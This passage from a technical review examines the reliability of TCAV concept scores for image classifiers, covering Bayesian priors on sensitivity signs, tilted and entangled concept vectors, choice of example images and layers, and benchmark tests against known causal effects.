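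Casella and Berger object that putting half the probability on a single point favours that point, and that experimenters usually want to know the direction of a difference, not just whether there is one. Berger and Sellke reply in effect that an exact zero stands in for a small interval around it. Berger and Sellke's view seems more relevant to concept tests when an analyst is testing many candidates, because many influences may be small compared with the sampling noise, even though few gradients are at exactly right angles to a concept's true direction.

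### A prior centred on zero

A gentler alternative to a spike at zero is a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ₀², where τ₀ is the typical size of an underlying sensitivity. The steps below are derived from Schnoor and colleagues' model but are not results from their paper.

With normal noise, the posterior is again normal:

- posterior mean = S × τ₀²/(τ₀² + τ²)
- posterior variance = τ₀²τ²/(τ₀² + τ²)

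Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the posterior sign probability:

P(μ > 0 | S) = Φ(κS/τ), with κ = τ₀/√(τ₀² + τ²)

This is the same smooth curve with a sharpness κ below 1. If typical influences are as large as the sampling noise, κ is 0.71, and photo B's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.71. As τ₀ grows, κ approaches 1 and the probability approaches its value under the flat prior.

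The formula also gives Multi-TCAV an interpretation that its averaging procedure doesn't suggest. Setting τ₀²/(τ₀² + τ²) equal to 1/(s − 1) and solving gives

τ₀² = τ²/(s − 2)

for s greater than 2. For that prior, the matched score is the exact posterior. With two batches, the prior is flat.

| Batches | Typical influence for which the match is the posterior | κ | Score for photo B |
|---|---|---|---|
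| 2 | unlimited (flat prior) | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | τ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.58τ | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35τ | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.24τ | 0.23 | 0.57 |

With five batches, the matched score is underconfident for someone who thinks all influences are equally plausible, but exactly right for someone who expects them to be about half the size of the noise. Schnoor and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they call it underconfident.

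It is harder to defend as a general rule. Sampling noise shrinks as the analyst adds examples, and with a fixed number of batches the implied τ₀ shrinks with it, even though the network and the concept stay the same. With a genuine prior, τ₀ would stay fixed and κ would rise. For example, if τ₀ equals the noise at 100 examples, κ is 0.71 at 100 examples, 0.89 at 400 and 0.97 at 1,600. For any influence that isn't zero, the choice between a normal prior and a flat one therefore matters less as examples are added.

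### Learning the prior from the data

An analyst who tests many concepts can estimate how large their influences typically are. Under the normal prior, and if τ₀ is the same multiple of the noise in every case, the standardised sensitivities have a variance of 1 + τ₀²/τ². Rearranging the formula for κ then gives

κ² = 1 − 1/(average of t²)

If the average of t² is 5, κ is 0.89. If the average is 1, the sensitivities vary no more than pure noise would, so κ is 0 and every score is 1/2. Learning the prior can therefore correct a flaw in the flat prior, because a large collection of neutral concepts would produce scores near 1/2 instead of scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

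*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) develops a more flexible version for fields such as genomics, where researchers estimate thousands of effects at once. The method takes each effect's estimate and standard error, which correspond to S and τ. It assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, and models it as a mixture of a spike at zero and zero-centred normal curves of different widths. It fits this mixture to all the estimates, with a penalty that favours a large spike, and then computes a posterior for each effect.

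Stephens reports the result as a local false sign rate, the probability of being wrong if we had to declare the effect positive or negative. In his example, an effect has a 0.95 probability of being negative, 0.03 of being zero and 0.02 of being positive. Declaring it negative would be wrong in the last two cases, so the local false sign rate is 0.05. He found that this rate is less sensitive to errors in the estimated size of the spike than the probability that the effect is exactly zero is. Leaving out the spike gives more accurate rates if no effect is zero, but makes the rates too low if some effects are zero.

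Lower bounds meant to hold 95% of the time held 93 to 96% of the time across all effects in five of his six kinds of simulation. In the sixth, where many effects were real but too close to zero to detect, they held only 87 to 90% of the time. This is a concern for concept scores, where such effects may be common. Among effects the method identified as positive, the bounds held only 84 to 86% of the time when the true effects were skewed but the method assumed they were symmetric.

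Whether κ should be the same for every photo depends on how the influences relate to the noise. If photos B, E and F all had the same typical influence of 0.5, their sharpness would be 0.89, 0.24 and 0.995. The probability for photo E, which has by far the noisiest sensitivity, would drop from 0.69 to 0.55, while photo F's would hardly change. But a longer gradient increases the underlying sensitivity as well as the noise, which is a reason to let τ₀ grow in proportion to τ and so use a single κ. Stephens allows for both cases and those in between.

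His assumption that the estimates are independent is harder to satisfy. The photos in a class share one CAV, so one unlucky draw of examples can shift all their sensitivities together, and the method would count the shared error as real influences. Learning the prior across many concepts, each with its own concept pictures and random pictures, would avoid most of this problem.

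## Why can a score calibrated for sampling noise still misjudge the concept?

The posterior sign probability concerns only μ, the sensitivity along the average CAV. If that CAV points in the wrong direction, μ is not the network's sensitivity to the concept, and more examples only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value.

Suppose that a step along the concept's true direction would raise a photo's zebra logit at a rate of 0.1, but the error in the average CAV subtracts 0.2, so μ is −0.1. With a sampling noise of 0.1, the posterior probability that μ is positive is typically Φ(−1) = 0.16. With sixteen times as many examples, the noise falls to 0.025 and the probability to Φ(−4) = 0.00003. Both probabilities are reasonable for μ, but the true sensitivity to the concept is positive, so the extra examples make the wrong conclusion about the concept seem nearly certain.

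### Unrelated signals tilt the classifier

A linear classifier gives weight to whatever helps it tell the concept examples from the others. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers for each picture. The first is the amount of stripes plus the amount of grass, and the second is the amount of grass alone. The amount of stripes is 1 in the striped pictures and 0 in the random ones, while grass has the same distribution in both sets. Adding stripes to a picture therefore changes its activation by (1, 0), which is also the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

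Grass makes the first number an unreliable sign of stripes, so the classifier does better by subtracting the second number from the first, which leaves only the stripes. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.71, −0.71), which point 45 degrees away from the direction in which stripes move the activation.

Now let the zebra logit be the first number plus twice the second, so that the gradient is (1, 2) for every photo. Adding stripes raises the logit by 1, and the difference of means gives a sensitivity of 1. The classifier's CAV gives 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, which has the wrong sign even though the classifier detects stripes perfectly.

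Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated signals distractors, and they derive the size of the tilt. Let the concept lie along the first axis and the distractor at an angle θ to the second, with a variance of 1, and let both entries also have independent noise with variance v. Among all weights that separate the two means equally well, the least noisy are proportional to

(1, −sin θ cos θ / (v + cos² θ))

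If the activations are normally distributed, logistic regression converges to this direction as the number of examples grows. With v = 0.1, the tilt is 40° for a distractor at θ = 45° and 53° for one at θ = 80°. The tilt is zero only when the distractor is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the concept.

The scale of the activations causes a similar problem. If a layer expressed one of its entries in units a thousand times smaller, that entry of the difference of means would grow a thousandfold, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression and its gradient would each shrink to a thousandth. Before the CAV is scaled to length 1, the entry's contribution to the sensitivity score would therefore stay the same for the difference of means but shrink to a millionth for the classifier.

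#### How much do pattern-based CAVs help?

The remedy that Pahde and colleagues propose is their pattern-based CAV, the difference of means. To test it, they needed pictures in which they could add or remove a concept themselves:

- They stamped a timestamp onto 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photos of skin lesions.
- They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a set of 12,611 for estimating children's bone age.
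- With FunnyBirds, a generator of synthetic birds, they made ten classes that each have one defining part, such as a certain beak in yellow. All the other parts are random.

The true direction for each picture was defined as the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In VGG16, an older image network, the pattern-based CAV had a higher cosine similarity to the true direction than the SVM's CAV at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. The SVM was better at identifying which pictures contained the concept. Rescaling the activations improved the classifiers' directions, but the pattern-based CAV was still closer to the true direction.

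The FunnyBirds classes also allow a test of the TCAV score. A network can only recognise a class by its defining part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the average distance from 0.5 was the maximum possible, 0.5, with pattern-based CAVs, but smaller with classifier-based CAVs. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached the maximum. Most of the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on unseen examples, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

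The FunnyBirds test is fairly lenient. It uses a score's distance from 0.5, which is the same for 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether the sign was right. Every concept in the test also mattered, so a method that gave every concept an extreme score would have passed.

Shortcut removal gives better evidence that the direction itself improved. Pahde and colleagues retrained their networks with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the CAV, then added timestamps to all the test pictures. VGG16's accuracy was 28% without the correction, 36% with the SVM's CAV and 69% with the pattern-based CAV. For a vision transformer, the accuracies were 67%, 61% and 73%. For a real artefact, band-aids next to the lesion, the choice of CAV made little difference to accuracy.

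### Concepts that come together

The difference of means cancels a distractor only if it is equally common in both sets of examples. Suppose that the striped pictures in the grass example also contain one more unit of grass on average, and that the network's zebra logit depends on grass alone. The means now differ by (2, 1), so the difference of means gives a sensitivity of 0.45. The classifier's CAV is still (0.71, −0.71), which gives −0.71. The correct sensitivity is zero, because adding stripes would not change the logit.

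Correlations of this kind are common in photographs. For instance, if most pictures showing a bird attribute come from a few species, the CAV may partly represent those species. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled if it also separates pictures with and without a second concept. They studied entanglement with Elements, a synthetic dataset of pictures that each contain several small objects. An analyst can set each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and decide which combinations can occur.

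Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the dataset. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles were red, the CAVs' similarity was slightly positive. When all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

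A slight similarity was enough to change the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on all combinations had high scores only for "stripes" and "triangle". The network that had seen red only on triangles also had a high score for "red", which is not part of the class definition. This network recognised the striped triangles in all 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures that contained them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not use "red" and that the score is misleading.

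The accuracy doesn't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. The perfect record shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle. But the network could still use red as extra evidence of a triangle, which wouldn't lower accuracy on data where every red object is a triangle. A picture of a red striped square would be a more informative test.

They also found that CAVs for colours that exclude each other tend to point away from each other, so "red" partly means "not blue and not green". They attribute this to the network, but some of it may come from how analysts construct CAVs. Suppose a network represents red, green and blue in three perpendicular directions of equal length, and the random pictures contain each colour equally often. Subtracting the random mean from the red mean gives a red CAV proportional to (2, −1, −1), and the green CAV is proportional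 to (−1, 2, −1). Their cosine similarity is −0.5, although the network's directions for red and green are perpendicular.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking whether their similarities make sense. This can reveal entanglement, but it doesn't separate the concepts, and it works only for concepts the analyst thought to include.

### The choice of example pictures

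Sampling noise covers only new draws from the same source, and changing the source can matter far more. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average area under the curve of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

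Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what else the collections contain. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. A posterior sign probability could be well calibrated for each collection yet close to 1 for one and close to 0 for the other. They advise choosing example pictures that resemble the network's training data. This makes the result more relevant to the network's normal use, but correlations in the training data would still affect the CAV.

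#### What is the concept compared with?

The verdict on a concept can depend on which non-concept pictures the analyst compares it with. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show that the average CAV from a difference of means is the true mean of the concept source minus the true mean of the non-concept source. A shift in the non-concept mean therefore moves the average CAV by the same amount in the opposite direction, however many pictures the analyst collects. They call the choice of non-concept pictures rather arbitrary, and they show that deliberately manipulating a CAV can raise or lower TCAV scores.

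In the first worked example, a small change in the mean of the random pictures can make the sensitivity of photo 4, whose gradient is (4, −3), positive or negative. The sensitivity was zero with a striped mean of (4, 5) and a random mean of (1, 1). It would be 0.71 if the random pictures came from a source with a mean of (1, 2), and −0.89 if that mean were (2, 1). Unlike the coin flips of a neutral concept, these differences would persist with unlimited examples.

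Nicolson and colleagues encountered this problem in a network that detects melanoma. They used 70 pictures and trained 30 CAVs for each medical concept. The CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate when the concepts were compared with random pictures of skin lesions, and 60 to 75% accurate when they were compared with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. But with the labelled pictures, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". This pattern disappeared with random pictures. It probably arose because the two CAVs shared a non-concept set and so contained the same subtracted mean.

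Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of medical CAVs could support an interpretation, even though many of the TCAV scores looked trustworthy. Those scores agreed across layers regardless of which non-concept images were used, and the irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. Stable and plausible scores are weak evidence that a CAV represents the concept in its label.

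The best non-concept set depends on the purpose. Comparing striped animals with random pictures gives a CAV that may partly represent "animal", while comparing them with unstriped animals comes closer to isolating stripes. Pairs of pictures that differ only in their stripes would be better still, but they are harder to obtain.

### The position of the concept

In most layers of a convolutional network, the activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture. If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the right, the CAV will have large entries mainly on the right side of the grid, and the gradient elsewhere will hardly affect the sensitivity score.

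Nicolson and colleagues measured concept scores in Elements for the class "striped triangles on the left". The scores for "striped" and "triangle" were high whether the CAVs came from ordinary examples or from examples on the left. When the CAVs came from examples on the right, the scores often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. An analyst who had only the examples on the right might conclude that stripes do not matter to the class.

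To check for this, they map the length of the CAV at each position of the grid. In the melanoma network, the map for "dark borders" was strong at the top and weak on the other sides. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAV more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers. But the map remained lopsided, so the examples were not the only cause. The network itself seems to encode dark borders differently at the top.

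### Which layer?

An analyst can calculate a CAV at any layer, and the result can depend on which layer they choose. In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer and no clear influence at earlier ones.

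A consistency score measures how much a network's layers agree on whether a concept's TCAV score is above or below the random baseline. It is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. The consistency score averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for the ResNet-50, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest (a consistency score of 0.5 or lower) in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively.

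The chain rule explains the disagreement between layers. Let v₁ be the CAV at an earlier layer and J the matrix of slopes that describes how the later layer's activation responds to the earlier one. The sensitivity along v₁ at the earlier layer equals the sensitivity along Jv₁ at the later layer, so if the later layer's CAV gives a different result, it must point in a different direction from Jv₁. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different components of a concept, and they recommend testing several layers. Agreement between layers makes a result more credible, but CAVs trained on the same example pictures can share the same error.

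#### What happens just before the output?

Many image networks end with a layer that multiplies the activation by a fixed set of weights w and adds a constant b:

h(a) = w · a + b

The gradient is then w for every input, so the sensitivity score is w · v for every photo. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score at the penultimate layer, just before this step, can only be 0 or 1. A score of 1 there is not informative about how many zebra photos the concept matters to, because sensitivity cannot vary between photos. The calibrated class score has the same limitation, since all the photos share one sensitivity, one noise level and therefore one posterior sign probability.

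Aslam and colleagues used this property. If earlier layers give much the same TCAV scores as the penultimate one, an analyst can calculate a single inner product instead of gradients. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between two layers' scores, for 28 concepts, five datasets and four networks. With a difference of means, agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one.

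For comparison, agreement would average 0.5 if the penultimate layer's scores were split evenly between 0 and 1 and the earlier layer's scores were unrelated to them. The table shows some of the stronger and weaker results.

| Network and data | 1st layer back | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
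| ResNet-50, ImageNet photos, SVM | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Inception v3, synthetic shapes | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-121, celebrity faces | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

All rows except the third use a difference of means, and the DenseNet-121 row skips one layer between the fourth and fifth columns.

Across 30 CAVs per concept, DenseNet-121's TCAV scores on the celebrity faces had an average standard deviation of 0.003, so they contained almost no sampling noise. Yet the last layer before the penultimate one gave nearly opposite scores for most concepts, so an analyst who looked only at the variation between runs would have trusted either set of scores.

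On ImageNet, scores from the SVM agreed better across layers than scores from the difference of means. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may find a worse direction in more complex problems, and recommend the SVM for those problems. Agreement between layers is indirect evidence about a CAV's direction, but it is a reason not to assume that pattern-based CAVs are always the best choice.

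Another of their tests shows why a clear score can be hard to interpret. In a network that separates blond from non-blond people, the "necktie" concept scored 1.00 for the non-blond class at every layer they tested, with no variation between runs. They take this as a sign that the CAV found the right direction, because over 99% of the blond people in the data wear no necktie. But most people who wear neckties are men, so the CAV may partly represent maleness. The score would look the same if the network had learned to associate men rather than neckties with darker hair.

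### A small step and a real change can have opposite effects

Even a CAV that points in exactly the right direction gives only the slope at the current activation. Adding or removing a concept is a larger change, and the slope can reverse along the way.

Let a be the amount of stripes, from 0 for a plain animal to 1 for an ordinary zebra, and suppose the zebra logit is

h(a) = 4a − 3a²

Adding the usual amount of stripes raises the logit from 0 to 1, but the logit peaks at two thirds of that amount and then falls. Its slope is 4 − 6a, where a is the amount of stripes relative to the usual amount, so the slope is −2 at a = 1. If every photo in the class shows a fully striped zebra, all the sensitivities are negative and the TCAV score is 0, although removing the stripes would lower every photo's logit. The posterior sign probability would also approach 0 as examples accumulate, because the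 slope really is negative.

Analysts usually calculate the score on members of the class, which often have the concept already. A small step along the CAV therefore tests what happens when a striped animal becomes more striped than usual. This may partly explain the contradictory results that Bjøru and colleagues found for arched eyebrows.

One response is to add up the slopes along a whole path instead of using the slope at one point. Integrated gradients does this, and Wenkmann and Garreau list it as the basis of Visual-TCAV, a method that also shows where in a picture a concept matters. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the change in the logit. But the path needs a starting point that represents the picture without the concept. If the analyst finds that point by moving back along a tilted CAV, the result is the exact effect of moving in the tilted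 direction, not the effect of removing the concept.

Concept gradients don't assume that a concept is a single direction. They describe it with a non-linear function of the activation, so the direction of "more striped" can differ between photos. This helps if the concept follows a curve in activation space, but the result is still a slope, and it would still be negative in the one-variable example.

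Concept activation regions replace the direction with a region of activation space that contains the concept examples and can have a curved boundary. The class score is the share of the class's activations that fall inside the region. This score avoids the problem with slopes because it doesn't use the gradient of the output. For the same reason, it measures whether the network represents zebras in the same way as striped things, not whether the zebra logit depends on the stripes.

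## How do the scores compare with known effects in image models?

Researchers check for CAVs that point in the wrong direction, an error that more examples cannot reveal, by testing the scores on networks whose use of a concept they already know, at least roughly. They either control what the network learns, or change the concept in its inputs and measure how the output responds.

### How can anyone know what a network uses?

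Researchers can plant a cue, such as a printed word, in the training data and control how often it matches the class. They then know exactly how reliable the cue was, but not how much the network learned to rely on it. If the cue matches the class in every training picture, a network can reach perfect accuracy by using the cue, the object or both. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses misleading cues that match the class in 98% of the training pictures in two datasets and 100% in a third. It then measures accuracy on 1,000 test pictures in which cue and class are unrelated, so a network that relies on the cue does badly.

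Pasting an object onto a scene gives firmer knowledge of the object's effect, because researchers can run the same network on two pictures that are identical except for the object and measure the exact difference between the outputs. However, a pasted dog may have a different effect from a dog that was in the room when the photo was taken.

Researchers can't simply paste a hair colour or skin pattern into a picture, so they use a generative model to produce the altered version. The measured effect is then only as trustworthy as the edit. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), for example, a classifier that recognises attributes had an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, of 0.58 on original bird photos and 0.42 on versions with altered attributes. For everyday scenes, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.42. People inspected the pairs that the classifier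 got wrong and removed 130 of the bird pairs.

### Words printed on photos

To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues printed a caption at the bottom of photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each caption named the photo's class unless a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced it, which happened with probability p, the noise level. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level between 0 and 1.

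To find out whether each network had used the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on photos without captions. High accuracy meant that it had used the picture. They then calculated TCAV scores for an "image" concept, using photos of the class as examples, and for a "caption" concept, using captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

For cabs, the accuracy results suggested that all four networks used the picture more than the caption, and the TCAV scores for the image concept were high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept.

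Kim and colleagues call their reference an approximate ground truth, and it is a fairly loose one. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture was sufficient, but the network may still have used the caption when there was one. Such a network might classify a plain photo of a cab correctly but change its prediction if "cucumber" were printed on it. Testing it on photos with wrong captions would have measured that effect. The experiment therefore supports TCAV's ranking of the two concepts and its trend across networks, but doesn't test the size of either concept's influence.

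Kim and colleagues also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to each network. The participants identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. They did not see TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better with them.

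### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) presents BAM, a benchmark that relies on knowing which of two networks a feature is more important to. Yang and Kim use this comparison because, in their view, nobody knows exactly how important a feature is to a network. BAM contains 100,000 pictures, each with an object from one of ten classes pasted at a random place onto a scene from one of ten classes. Every combination of object class and scene class occurs equally often.

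One ResNet-50 was trained to name the object and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When the scenes were replaced with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object network's didn't fall. The object network clearly depends on the objects far more than the scene network does.

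TCAV passed this test. Its scores for objects differed more between the two networks than those of any heatmap method, with Grad-CAM close behind. But taking a difference cancels any error that the two scores share. Scores of 1.0 and 0.5 have the same difference as scores of 0.5 and 0, although they would lead an analyst to quite different conclusions about the scene network.

For a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. They pasted a dog into every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The bamboo forest class always had the dog. The more classes share the dog, the less it helps to identify a bamboo forest. The table shows each network's accuracy on bamboo forests.

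| Scene classes with the dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without it (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Drop (percentage points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Of all the methods, TCAV's scores had the highest correlation with these drops. A high correlation is easier to get here than it sounds, because the drops fall into two groups, with six between 14 and 21 points and four near zero. A score that took one value for the first six networks and another for the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with the drops. The test therefore shows that TCAV can distinguish a network that uses the dog from one that doesn't, but gives little evidence of whether it can measure how much a network uses the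 dog.

The examples were also unusually favourable. Yang and Kim trained the dog CAV on 100 scenes with a pasted dog and 100 with no pasted object, so the two sets differed in little except the dog. This avoids most of the correlations that distort CAVs trained on ordinary photos.

### Exact effects and TCAV scores

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV scores with the causal concept effect (CaCE), the average change in a network's output when someone adds the concept. In their simplest dataset, each picture contains one bar. The network has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is the bar's colour. The program that draws the bars can redraw any of them in the other colour, so the effect can be calculated exactly.

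In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, and the CaCE was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. When colour and orientation were unrelated, both measures were zero.

Goyal and colleagues also pasted an object of fixed size at a fixed place in scenes. They had to choose two scene classes that networks easily confuse, "bathroom" and "shower", because networks trained on more distinct classes did not use the object, however well it predicted the class. A planted cue's reliability therefore does not show how much a network uses the cue.

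For ordinary photos, they estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder turns a code, a class and a concept value back into a picture. They made one estimate by decoding random codes with and without the concept, and another by encoding real pictures and decoding them with the concept value switched. The table compares both estimates with the reference effect. The percentages are the share of pictures in each of the two classes that have the concept.

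| Data | Shares with the concept | Reference effect | VAE, random codes | VAE, real pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars: red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Scenes: pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
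| | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Faces: blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| | 98% and 2% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| | 95% and 5% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. Its scores clearly fail to measure effect size here, since effects from 0.00 to 0.69 all get scores above 0.7. But a TCAV score is a share of positive signs, so even a perfect one wouldn't match the size of the effect. The scores are much better at ranking the networks. They put the four networks in exactly the right order for the pasted object, and their order is nearly right in the other two datasets. Every nonzero effect in the table is positive, so the comparison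 can't show whether TCAV would detect a negative one.

The score of 1.0 at zero effect is the most damaging result, but it has two possible explanations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class distorted the TCAV score, and a tilted CAV would produce this result. The other possibility is that they measured the effect on probabilities, while TCAV uses logits. If red raised the logit difference between the classes from 10 to 11, the probability would rise only from 0.99995 to 0.99998. The CaCE would then round to zero, even though every sensitivity could be positive. Measuring the effect on the logits would distinguish the two explanations.

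The reference is least reliable for faces. No program can redraw a real person with blonde hair, so Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, another image generator, to approximate the true effect. The close agreement in those rows shows that the two generators lead to similar estimates, but both could be wrong. For bars, switching the concept in real pictures gave an estimate of 0.04 when the exact effect was 0.39.

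They also ran the comparison on handwritten digits, with a typical colour for each digit and seven levels of colour variation. The exact effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058 as the colours became less informative. The random-code estimate stayed within 0.003 of the exact effect, while the TCAV score fell from 0.16 to 0.117. These effects are average absolute changes over the ten digit probabilities, so they don't show whether a probability rose or fell.

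Two checks can expose a bad generator even when the true effect is unknown. The first uses the class itself as the concept. The effect should be large, and for digits it was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The maximum is 0.2 because one probability can fall by 1 and another rise by 1, and the sizes of the changes are averaged over ten classes. The second check uses a random label unrelated to the picture. The effect should be near zero, and it was 0.003. Goyal and colleagues note that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

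### Tests from 2026

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* tests a CAV-based score on OpenFlamingo, an image-and-text model. The score is the average sensitivity, so it keeps the magnitude that TCAV discards. The researchers fine-tuned the model to answer "positive" or "negative" to drawings of simple shapes. They used eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, and varied how strongly each feature correlated with the answer. They then measured each feature's effect using 200 test pictures in which all combinations were equally common.

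Across 800 cases, the correlation between score and effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the score failed for the two pairs that concern position, top or bottom and left or right. These results make the score look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers changed the concept words for two pairs after the planned words did not give significant scores. They looked at the highest-ranked words and used those instead, for example replacing "empty" and "filled" with "loops" and "spots". A simpler method that only correlates a picture's match to the word with the model's output did slightly better.

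The simpler method performed poorly when the researchers changed one feature's correlation with the answer between training and testing. The first feature matched the answer perfectly in both sets. The second appeared in 10% of positive and 90% of negative training pictures, but in 80% of positive and 20% of negative test pictures. Across 60 fine-tuned models, the CAV-based score for the second feature was negative in 92%, compared with 18% for the simpler method.

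This is direct evidence about the scores' signs, although the 92% counts every negative score as correct. The perfect feature was enough to get every training answer right, so some models may have ignored the other feature. Comparing each score with that model's measured effect would have been a stricter test of the sign.

#### Networks trained to detect one concept

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* uses real skin photographs. The researchers trained each control network to detect a single concept, such as pigmentation, and then checked whether TCAV gave that concept the highest of seven scores. But they don't know which features each network uses to detect its concept.

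Their first controls show how easily such a reference can be confounded. For a bluish-white veil over the lesion, they used the quarter of pictures with the highest veil estimates and the quarter with the lowest. But almost no pictures show a veil, and only 41 of 33,126 had an estimate of 0.5 or more. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in visible blood vessels, so vessels gave the network a strong signal to learn from. TCAV still passed this control because its concept examples were chosen using the same estimates and therefore also mixed veil with vessels.

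The researchers then paired pictures that differed strongly in one concept and very little in the other six. They ran 16 such controls, four for each of four concepts. To pass a control, TCAV had to rank the right concept first, with a score significantly different from that of random CAVs, in at least six of eight combinations of layer, example set and test pictures. It passed 11 and failed for all four vision transformers and one ResNet-50. An alternative method, which altered the concepts with a diffusion model and measured the change in the logit, passed all 16.

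That comparison favours the diffusion model a little, because the generator and the controls were trained on the same labels. The alternative method also passed all 12 controls built from a second set of labels, but the researchers didn't run TCAV on those. Its edits also changed concepts they weren't meant to change. According to a separate classifier, the edit meant to increase pigmentation raised it by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil by 7.2.

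They also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels. Its largest TCAV score, measured from the random baseline, was 83% of the typical value for networks trained on the real labels, well above the 25% limit they had set beforehand. This may be a less serious false alarm than it looks, because a network trained on shuffled labels can still respond to what a picture shows. Of 18 such networks, 11 responded most to the pigmentation edit, though only weakly.

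### U-ACE: a Bayesian estimate of importance

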